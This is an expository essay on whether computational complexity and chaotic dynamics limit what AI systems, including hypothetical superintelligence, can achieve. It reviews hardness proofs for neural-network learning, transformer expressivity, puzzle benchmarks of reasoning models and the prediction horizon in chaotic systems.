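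Replacing a hard problem with an easier one is a common strategy. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car with poor vision can carry a laser scanner. Gwern's best example is espionage. According to documents Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency rarely needed to break a cipher mathematically. Instead, it intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped private cables, and obtained keys by theft or court order.

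Some valuable problems can't be replaced with easier ones. An attacker who wants a particular encrypted file, and can't get at its owner or the owner's devices, has to find the key, and the defender chose the encryption because that is hard to do. An engineer who must guarantee that a chip never gives a wrong result can't settle for testing most of its possible states, but she can often redesign the chip to make the guarantee easier to prove. An AI should therefore run into computational hardness most often where an opponent or nature determines the problem.

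### Whether resources can keep up

Two systems' running times can grow at the same exponential rate while one system is much faster. Gwern notes that careful programming and specialised chips can make a program faster by several orders of magnitude. By the formula above, a thousandfold speed-up adds 10/c to the largest problem size a system can solve. That is a gain of 1,000 if c is 0.01 but only 10 if c is 1, so pointing to constant factors rebuts the argument only for problems with a small c.

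The other way to keep up is to buy more computing power. Gwern objects that Naam's model fixes the resources at each stage. If every design gets ten times as much work as before, the ceiling under the square law rises from 4 to 40. If difficulty instead doubles with each added level of intelligence, the same increase raises the ceiling from 4 to only about 8.4. Which difficulty curve applies therefore matters far more than the fact that it isn't linear.

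Naam also points to Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Although these processors helped design the next ones, the time needed for each doubling of capacity stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence against a sudden takeoff. But capacity also kept doubling for decades, even though each doubling took more research than the one before, which is evidence against gains shrinking to nothing.

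The debate has since moved from complexity theory to measurements of AI research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he still expected AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress has sped up but that each further unit requires more research spending. METR, by contrast, guessed that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80%, after ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

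These findings are compatible because progress can speed up while each step takes more work, as long as spending and the help from AI grow faster than the work required. Genewein and colleagues describe this as a race between two exponentials, and say it is hard to tell early on which will grow faster. They estimate that even without growth in investment, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. For a problem of size n that takes 2 to the power cn steps, a fourfold cut each year would still add 2/c to the solvable size annually.

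### How much a small advantage is worth

Even if AI could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, the consequences might not be small. Gwern's version of the argument from computational hardness includes two steps that its supporters usually leave out, namely that a slightly larger solution brings a slightly larger reward, and that slightly larger rewards have small long-term effects.

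Chess is a counterexample, because searching deeper can make a win nearly certain even though the computing required grows exponentially with depth. In programs of the 1980s and 1990s, looking one half-move further ahead took very roughly six times as much computing and added something like 100 to 200 rating points. Gwern compares the program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882. The difference of 476 points, or roughly 2.4 to 4.8 half-moves by the older measure, gives Komodo an expected score of 94%. Without draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The comparison is rough because programs and people earn their ratings in separate tournaments.

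Business can work similarly. Gwern notes that a delivery company's profit is only a few per cent of its revenue, so removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning would give it a major advantage. At a 3% profit margin, cutting all costs by 1% raises profit by about a third.

Such advantages last only while competitors lack them. A rival can buy the same planning software, and competition then lowers prices, so most of the gain goes to customers. Improvements also bring smaller gains as performance nears perfection. The best chess programs now draw nearly every game against one another from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions. A small lead can therefore have large effects when few systems have it and performance is still some way below the best possible.

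### What human brains show

Human brains prove that human-level ability is physically feasible, so no theorem about computation can rule out an AI that matches people. Hardness could stop AI below the human level only if finding the right design is itself intractable, which is a question about learning.

The constraints that shaped human brains have little to do with computational complexity, so brains are no guide to how far above the human level a limit might be. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, the adult brain already uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy, and nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the mathematical limits on problem-solving were also at the human level.

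Gwern compares neuron counts across animals. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as good at catching mice, so returns per neuron probably diminish. Yet the 113-fold increase from cats to humans gave one species control over most of the planet. Neuron counts measure computing power only crudely, but the comparison shows that more computing power can have very large effects even when returns diminish.

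Humans are also closer to the best possible performance in some tasks than in others. An attentive adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no intelligence could do better. In Go, a 2021 analysis that Gwern cites found that professionals lose about 1.2% of their chance of winning with every move, which leaves much room for improvement over a whole game. Nobody has a comparable measure for running a company or doing science. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AIs working together, because the advantages of digital systems keep growing with computing power.

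### DeepMind's list of limits

Genewein and colleagues say that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and list the limits it would face. Turing's halting problem limits what any machine can compute. Gödel's theorem limits what it can prove, because any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Computational complexity limits what is practical to compute. Physics limits how fast signals travel, how much information fits into a region of space, and which arrangements of matter anyone can build. An AI would also have to act on imprecise measurements, which matters most in chaotic systems.

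When a method's steps grow exponentially with the size of the problem, physical limits can nearly cap the size it can handle. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The Sun's entire output for a year, roughly 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules, would be enough for about 2¹⁸¹ erasures. If each step erased just one bit, that energy would allow trying every way to load two trucks with about 181 parcels, compared with 85 on today's supercomputer. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this limit. The limit also applies to the brute-force method rather than to the problem itself, so a better method, such as the textbook one for real parcels, avoids it in practice.

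Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could achieve particular goals, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. To establish that computational hardness rules out such a goal, someone would have to show that every way of achieving it requires solving a hard problem.

### AIXI as an upper bound

Genewein and colleagues also describe AIXI, an idealised agent devised by co-author Marcus Hutter, as a theoretical upper limit on intelligence. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions. A program k bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so simple explanations count for more. As observations come in, AIXI lowers the weight of programs that predicted them badly, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward over the remaining hypotheses.

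Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward across all computable environments, with the same weighting towards simple ones. By construction, no agent scores higher than AIXI.

A simplified case shows how little data such an agent needs. Suppose it only has to predict a stream of yes-or-no observations produced by a fixed 1,000-bit program. It predicts whichever answer comes from the programs with more total weight. Each time it is wrong, it discards the programs that made the same wrong prediction, which have at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the weight of the correct program. The agent therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the stream continues.

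The argument from hardness is essentially correct for an AI built as a brute-force approximation of AIXI. AIXI itself is uncomputable, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs will run forever without making a prediction. Hutter also described a computable version, which considers only programs up to a certain length and limits how long each can run. With a length limit of 1,000 bits, it would have to run around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs for every decision, far more than the 2¹⁸¹ steps that a year of sunlight could power. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for only linear improvements in intelligence.

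Today's systems are large networks trained to predict huge amounts of text, without searching through all programs. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this training can be seen as a rough approximation of AIXI's predictor that improves with scale. They think this gives some support, though incomplete and inconclusive, to the view that current methods could go well beyond the human level. They also accept that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for an AI that has to be useful in this one. Nobody can calculate the score of a person or of AIXI, so the upper bound doesn't show how far apart they are.

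## Hardness results for machine learning and language models

Training a neural network is a search for numbers that make the network reproduce a set of examples. In the worst case this search is NP-hard. Some critics have used such results to argue that machine learning can't produce a human-like AI, or that a language model can't do complicated work even after training.

### Fitting a network of three units

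Early neural networks consisted of threshold units. Each unit multiplies each input by an adjustable number, called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. One unit can't compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so its threshold can't be negative. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The sum of the weights then exceeds the threshold too, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made such limits famous in 1969.

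Two units that feed into a third can compute this function if they have the right weights. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that finding such weights is hard in general. Given a list of examples and their correct outputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this three-unit network right on all of them.

The core of the proof is a reduction from the problem of dividing players into two teams so that every group on a given list has members in both. The reduction turns this into a training problem by giving the network one input per player, which is 1 if the player is present. The correct output is 1 when nobody is present, 0 when only one player is present, and 1 when exactly the members of a listed group are present. A few extra examples force the third unit to output 1 only when both of the others do.

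Suppose suitable weights exist. For each player alone, at least one of the first two units must output 0, and we assign the player to that unit's team. A unit that outputs 1 for the empty list has a negative threshold, so each player on its team has a weight at or below that negative number. Adding several such weights only lowers the total, so the unit also outputs 0 for any group drawn entirely from its team. But both units must output 1 for every group on the list, so no group can lie within one team. Conversely, any valid division into teams gives suitable weights. A fast method for training three units would therefore solve the coach's problem, which is NP-complete.

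### Why large networks train anyway

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, stress that this is a worst-case result and doesn't make every practical training task hard. The result also assumes a network of fixed size, which matters even more. Finding weights is easy if the first layer has one unit for every example. A random choice of weights places the examples at different points along a line. One unit can then switch on between each example and the next, and the final unit adds or subtracts 1 wherever the correct output changes. This works for any list of examples in which no input appears with two different outputs.

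Engineers don't build networks this way, but they do make them far larger than the minimum. They also use units that respond gradually instead of switching at a threshold, so a small change in a weight changes the error slightly and the training program can calculate which changes reduce it. Around 2018 several groups proved that training this way fits any consistent data set if the network is wide enough, although the early proofs required widths far beyond those in use. Engineers also rarely need a perfect fit, since a low average error is usually enough.

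A network must also do well on new cases, not only fit its training examples. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 small photographs random labels, and a standard network still learned to reproduce every label. On new photographs such a network does no better than chance, because the labels had no pattern to learn. So a large network can fit nearly anything, but its performance on new cases depends on whether the data contain a regularity that it tends to pick up.

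Cryptographers believe that some short, fast programs produce outputs that look random to every efficient test. If they are right, no efficient learner can learn to predict these programs from examples, whatever the size of its network. A learner that predicted new outputs better than by guessing would itself be an efficient test that distinguished them from random ones. The next argument depends on whether human behaviour could be similarly hard to learn.

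### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can observe as many pairs of situations and human behaviours as she likes, with no errors or bias in the data. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She also knows that some program of at most K bits behaves as she wants.

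Her target is very low. For each situation s, which n bits describe, there is a set of behaviours B_s that a person might show, out of a larger set B of possible behaviours. Choosing at random succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. If two of ten behaviours are human-like, that is 20%. Dr Ingenia has to find a program whose success rate is at least

|B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Her method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of succeeding doesn't shrink faster than that either.

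The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a source of random examples, each consisting of n bits and a yes-or-no answer, with a promise that either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts the answer perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to decide which case holds. Shuichi Hirahara's work from 2022 implies that this is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

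Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were human behaviour, with K equal to k, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. They repeat this many times and keep the best program. If it beats chance, a good program of that size exists, so the first case holds. If every attempt fails, the second case almost certainly holds. The method would thus solve an intractable problem quickly, so it can't exist.

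Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language or reasoning, because if engineers could build these separately and combine them efficiently, they would have a fast way to build the whole.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed, and that nothing in it is specific to people. The reduction needs a learning method that works on any examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, including ones built to hide their pattern. The proof doesn't exclude a method that learns only human behaviour,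 because such a method would be useless for that problem.

The same error would be easy to spot with satisfiability. The general problem is NP-complete, but 2-SAT, the version with at most two entries per clause, has a fast algorithm. A proof that the general problem is hard therefore doesn't show that 2-SAT is hard. Guerzhoy also applies the argument to recognising objects in photographs. If learning from arbitrary examples is intractable, the same reasoning would imply that this task is intractable too, yet neural networks learned it years ago.

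He sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a precise definition of "human-like" to show that the hard cases are among the human ones. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Restricting the claim to a difficult part of human behaviour doesn't help much, because that part would then need a precise definition.

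According to a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), the proof does establish that, under standard assumptions, an efficient program can sample from some functions that systems like language models can't learn. This is close to what cryptographers already believed.

The dispute is therefore about whether Dr Ingenia knows anything about human behaviour beyond the fact that some program of limited size produces it. The theorem applies if she knows nothing else, because her method must then work for any behaviour such a program could produce, but not if she may use a method that happens to suit people. Van Rooij and colleagues weaken their case by allowing her any method that could ever exist, including one that ignores the data and prints a finished program for human behaviour. Nobody knows that program, but an intractability proof has to cover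 unknown methods too.

The evidence also suggests that human behaviour is learnable to a useful degree. The theorem predicts that as situations grow more complex, a feasible AI can't keep even a small advantage over random choice. But language models continue human text acceptably vastly more often than random strings of letters would, and they usually predict the next word better when they have more of the preceding text. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such systems are wrong in exponentially many situations, but a system can be wrong in that many and still be right nearly always. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ situations of 1,000 bits, so a system that is wrong in one in a million of them is still wrong in about 2⁹⁸⁰.

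Guerzhoy also argues from evolution, noting that physical processes on Earth have already produced organisms that talk. If producing them is intractable unless P equals NP, then either the two classes are equal or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This counts against the claim that human-like minds are infeasible by any route, but it isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because evolution didn't work from recordings of human behaviour. Children come closer to Dr Ingenia's situation because they learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, starting with an inductive bias that fits into a genome of less than a gigabyte.

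The theorem does refute one careless argument for optimism, that enough data and computing power must be able to find a program that behaves like a person because such a program exists. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular method will succeed. Van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim about decoys in a 2026 article for psychologists, which Radboud University presents in *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*.

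### What one pass of a transformer can compute

Even if training succeeds, the design of the network limits what it can compute. Guerzhoy gives the example of n-gram models, which can't add two numbers of arbitrary length because they predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. A critic who likens modern language models to n-gram models is therefore making a claim about what the design can compute, whereas many of the sceptical arguments Guerzhoy examined are about what it can learn.

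Modern language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a list of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each pass, it produces one new token and adds it to the text for the next pass. During a pass, the text goes through a fixed number of layers, around a hundred in some large models. Each layer processes all tokens at the same time. For each token, it computes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens and puts the result through a small network. Longer text increases the amount of computation in each layer but not the number of layers.

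In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal compared a transformer with a circuit of threshold gates, which behave like the units in Blum and Rivest's network. Such gates can add up any number of numbers in a fixed number of stages, because a stage can have as many gates as it needs. Each layer of the transformer therefore corresponds to a fixed number of stages, and so does a whole pass. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have at most roughly log N bits for a text of N tokens. For long texts, this allows more precision than real models have, since their precision is fixed.

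TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting. It probably doesn't include tasks in which every step depends on the one before, such as tracking the order of five cups as someone repeatedly swaps them. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that following an arbitrary sequence of such rearrangements is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer can follow arbitrarily long sequences in one pass. Their belief is also unproven, and nobody has even proved that some problem in P lies outside TC⁰.

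### Written steps and tools

A language model can track the cups as a person might, by writing down their order after every swap. Each pass then only has to read the last line and apply one more swap, which is easy. Writing intermediate steps in this way is called chain of thought, and reasoning models do a lot of it before they answer.

Merrill and Sabharwal analysed this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). What a transformer can do depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, N:

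| Written steps | What a suitable transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log N | slightly more at most |
| proportional to N | any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| any polynomial in N | exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows require small changes to the standard design. With these changes, the written text works like the tape of a Turing machine, and each pass carries out one of the machine's steps.

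These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A transformer that could follow the cups perfectly might still make mistakes after a few hundred swaps because it learned an imperfect rule. Written steps also take time and money, and a polynomial number of steps can be very large.

Tools remove the limit with less computation. A model that can run programs can follow a million swaps by writing a few lines of code and running them on an ordinary processor. For a scheduling problem, it can translate the conditions into a formula and call a SAT solver. Like every other computer, the combined system still can't solve NP-complete problems quickly in the worst case if P differs from NP.

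### Sikka and Sikka on agents

Sikka and Sikka (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Hallucination Stations*. They argue that language models can't carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, and neither can agents, which are systems that use a language model to take actions such as booking travel or writing software. They also argue that one agent can't reliably check another's work on tasks beyond that complexity.

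Sikka and Sikka estimate that a pass over a prompt of N tokens, with d numbers representing each token, takes about N²·d operations, regardless of the task. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that a machine can solve more problems when it has more time, so some problems need more steps than this. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, for some n smaller than N, the model will unavoidably "hallucinate", by which they mean give an answer that is wrong or right only by accident.

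The arithmetic doesn't support this. Since n is smaller than N, n³ is smaller than N²·n, so it can exceed N²·d only if n is larger than d. The model they measured, Llama-3.2-3B, uses 3,072 numbers per token, so their formula rules out nothing until n exceeds 3,072. The simplified formula also greatly understates the model's work, because it leaves out the number of layers and a term that grows with d². They counted 109,243,372,873 operations for a 17-token prompt, whereas 17² × 3,072 is only about 890,000.

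One of their main examples is multiplying two matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the usual method. But a prompt that contains two n-by-n matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d, which is more than n³. Strassen's method is faster than the usual one. Matrix multiplication also suits a transformer's design, because each entry of the answer is a sum of products and doesn't depend on the other entries. Following the cups takes far fewer operations, but a transformer probably can't do it in one pass for long sequences. Counting operations is therefore a poor way to find a transformer's limits, and measuring the depth of the computation is a better one.

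A larger problem is that the bound applies only to a single pass, and a model that writes a thousand tokens makes a thousand passes. Sikka and Sikka doubt that the extra passes help, partly because each one has the same limited complexity. But each step of a Turing machine changes only one symbol, and enough of these steps can carry out any algorithm.

Their other reason is better. Many tasks would require far more reasoning tokens than a model may use. One of their examples is listing every possible string of k tokens. The token limit rules this out when k is large, but no person or computer could finish such a list either. For less extreme tasks, a larger token allowance would be enough, and a tool can often do the work with far fewer tokens.

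Sikka and Sikka argue that checking can be harder than doing, and give the example of checking a claim that a certain route through 20 cities is the shortest. Checking by brute force would mean comparing the route with around 10¹⁷ others, but the exact method from 1962 needs only about 400 million steps, which takes less than half a second at a billion steps a second. An agent could run that method, or ask the other agent for a certificate like the one for the 85,900-point tour. Most users would only want to know whether the route is shorter than their current one, which takes 20 additions.

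Sikka and Sikka accept that several language models working together can do more than one model alone, and that engineers are building systems that combine models with more rigorous software. This concession covers most agents in use, because an agent that calls the same model a thousand times, with each call taking the previous call's output as input, can do whatever a thousand copies could do by taking turns. Their advice to take extreme care where accuracy matters is sensible because models make mistakes, not because a theorem forces them to.

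### Testing language models on 3-SAT

If theorems don't settle what trained models can do, experiments may help. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra et al., 2025) tests language models on random 3-SAT. An earlier version of the study, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), explains that planning, logical reasoning and many other tasks reduce to 3-SAT. Experimenters can also adjust the difficulty of random formulas by changing the ratio of clauses to variables, since the hard ones have a ratio near 4.27. The study compares a model's performance at easy and hard ratios to separate reasoning from statistical shortcuts.

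If a test only requires a model to decide whether a solution exists, the model could answer yes when the formula has few clauses and no when it has many. It would be right almost every time far from the threshold but only about half the time near it. A dip in accuracy at the threshold might therefore come from a model that searches and fails, or from one that doesn't search at all. Requiring the solution itself is a stricter test, because a random assignment satisfies a formula with 20 variables and 85 clauses only about once in 85,000 tries.

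Poor results on formulas with 20 variables wouldn't be evidence of a computational limit, because a simple program can try all of the million or so assignments in a fraction of a second. A model that fails has probably lost track of its working or never learned a systematic method. Intractability becomes relevant only for random formulas with hundreds of variables, where the best exact solvers struggle too.

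### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple led by Parshin Shojaee and Iman Mirzadeh published the best-known experiment of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together.

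The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but by ten discs its accuracy was about zero. Close to the point of failure, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Sikka and Sikka cite this collapse in support of their view.

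Critics soon found problems with the tests. In a reply he wrote with the Claude model, Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution. Under the rules, a boat for three people can't bring six or more pairs across, yet the Apple team had counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of space for their answers. In a small trial, he asked several of them for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, and they wrote it correctly in under 5,000 tokens. He later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

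The objection about space is only partly right. If each move takes about ten tokens, 15 discs need some 330,000 tokens, far above the experiment's limit of 64,000, but ten discs need only about 10,000. The unsolvable puzzles don't explain every failure either, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed on a solvable river crossing with just 11 moves. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests. When given only solvable river crossings, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi they still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could work through the moves in stages.

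The Tower of Hanoi is a strange choice for a test of computational limits, because it is long rather than hard. A simple rule gives every move, and the number of moves is exponential only because the answer is that long. Small error rates are enough to produce a sudden collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right with a fixed probability, independently of the others:

| Discs | Moves | No mistakes at 99.9% per move | No mistakes at 99.99% per move |
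|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero | 4% |

In this model, making a tenth as many mistakes moves the collapse up by only three or four discs, so the collapse could look like a fixed limit to someone testing a single generation of language models. The model doesn't explain why the language models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, which suggests that they were also stopping early.

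All these scores are for models from the first half of 2025. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues avoided the collapse with a small model from the same period, GPT-4.1 mini. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It asked the model for one move at a time, repeated each question, and accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other. If a model is wrong once in a thousand answers and its mistakes are independent, a wrong move wins the vote about once in a billion times. The chance of any mistake in a million moves is then about 0.1%. Meyerson's team supplied the rule for choosing each move, so the experiment tested how reliably a system can carry out a long plan, but not whether it could have found the plan itself.

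## Chaos and the horizon of prediction

Meyerson's team got rid of a language model's mistakes by asking every question several times. Weather forecasters can't get rid of their errors by repeating a calculation, because every repetition starts from the same inaccurate measurements.

### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if it follows a fixed rule, stays within bounds, and exponentially amplifies small differences in its starting state. Without bounds, an error can grow exponentially and still stay small relative to the quantity being predicted. An error in a savings account's starting balance, for example, grows exponentially with interest, but the balance grows just as fast, so a 1% error is still 1% decades later. In a chaotic system, the error grows until it is as large as the range of possible states.

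A simple chaotic rule is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole-number part, and repeat. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. After eight steps the number is 0.8, but starting from 0.301 would give 0.056.

Writing the numbers in binary explains the difference. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the leading digit. The first binary digit determines whether a number is in the lower or upper half of the range. Someone who has measured the first 30 digits of the starting number can tell which half each of the first 30 numbers is in, but can only guess for the 31st, which depends on the next digit.

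The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which small errors grow. An initial error δ becomes about δe^(λt) after time t, so it doubles every (ln 2)/λ units of time. For the doubling rule, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. If λ is negative, errors shrink, as they do for a pendulum with friction, which ends up hanging straight down wherever it starts. The exponent is an average because most chaotic systems amplify errors faster in some states than in others, which is one reason the weather is easier to forecast some weeks than others.

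### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecast is useful as long as its error stays below some tolerance Δ. It stops being useful at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely divides δ by ten, which adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon. The gain is the same however precise the measurement already was. Doubling the horizon requires squaring the ratio Δ/δ, so a forecaster who could tolerate thousandfold growth in error would have to tolerate millionfold growth.

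| System | Time for an error to double | Time added by ten times the precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball between three discs | 0.43 bounces | 1.4 bounces |
| Large weather systems | about 1 day | about 3.3 days |
| Orbits of the inner planets | about 3.5 million years | about 11.5 million years |

Some chaotic systems can be predicted far ahead. Jacques Laskar showed in 1989 that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but astronomers can still calculate them for tens of millions of years. The formula for the prediction horizon assumes that the forecaster knows the system's rule exactly. Real weather models use a slightly wrong rule, so they add new errors at every step.

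### Twelve bounces of a pinball

On the blog of the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger calculates the prediction horizon for a simplified pinball table. It has three discs of radius R = 2 cm, arranged in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces off the discs without losing speed.

Suppose two balls approach a disc on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disc is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles. In a nearly head-on collision, the angles differ by d/R, and the bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by 2d/R. After another 5 cm, when they can hit the next disc, they are 2dL/R apart, which is 5d. Glancing collisions separate them even more. The error grows at least fivefold with every bounce, so λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

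An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over 12 bounces, reaching 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disc, so if two balls start an atom's width apart, one could hit the middle of a disc that the other misses. Someone who places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, adds fewer than nine bounces.

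Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. He argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out the precision needed to predict further, since fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. But for an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, this trade-off only matters at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a ten-millionth of an atom's width. In an ideal game the quantum limit would be about 22 bounces. Heat and the roughness of real surfaces would probably spoil the prediction much earlier. Heninger's main point holds despite his mistake, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

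### Missing information, not missing computation

A chaotic system that starts twice from exactly the same state does exactly the same thing both times. This makes chaos different from the randomness of radioactive decay, where, according to standard quantum mechanics, nothing about an atom determines when it will decay. A chaotic system can also be simple. The pinball table has only a ball and three discs, while a mechanical watch has more than a hundred parts and is accurate to within seconds a day.

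NP-hard problems are hard because of the computation they require, even when no information is missing. A list of parcels and their weights determines whether the trucks can be balanced, and enough computing time will always produce the answer. A computer can calculate 12 bounces of a pinball in microseconds, but the measurements lack the digits that determine the later bounces. With those digits, the calculation would still be easy. Predicting T steps of the doubling rule requires about T binary digits, and the work grows only as a small power of T.

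Doubling the computing power lets the brute-force method load one more parcel. Similarly, doubling the precision of the measurements extends a forecast by the time it takes an error to double, but a faster computer doesn't make the measurements more precise.

More computing helps weather forecasters indirectly. Instruments cover the atmosphere unevenly, so forecasting centres estimate its current state by combining millions of observations with a recent forecast. With more computing, they can make better use of the observations and run a model that is closer to how the atmosphere behaves. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that forecasts seem to have improved linearly. They guess that this is because exponentially more computing went into a problem that gets exponentially harder with each extra day forecast. An AI might get more out of the existing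 observations than people do, but it can't recover details that no observation contains.

### What stays predictable

Knowing a starting number to 30 digits isn't enough to predict where the doubling rule will take it after a thousand steps. But for almost every starting number, the sequence spends half its time in the lower half of the range. Averages like this one don't depend on the missing digits.

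The same distinction applies to climate prediction. A meteorologist can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but can be confident that July will be warmer than January, because the seasons depend on sunlight, not on today's weather. Likewise, the effect of carbon dioxide on the average temperature depends mainly on how much heat enters and leaves the atmosphere.

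For days near the horizon, forecasters use an ensemble forecast, running a model many times from slightly different starting states. If 30 of 50 runs produce rain on Thursday, the forecast might give a 60% chance of rain. Slowly changing conditions such as ocean temperatures also make some seasonal averages predictable months ahead.

Heninger and Johnson point out that even averages can be unpredictable. Some systems have several possible long-run patterns, and a tiny difference at the start can determine which one they follow. In others, the averages themselves drift chaotically. Even then, some regularities may survive, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find regularities of this kind that people have missed.

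### Lorenz's two results

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, wanted to repeat part of a weather simulation with 12 variables. He typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which gave 0.506 where the computer's memory had held 0.506127. Within about two simulated months, the new weather no longer resembled the old. Two years later he published a much simpler system that behaves in the same way:

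- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

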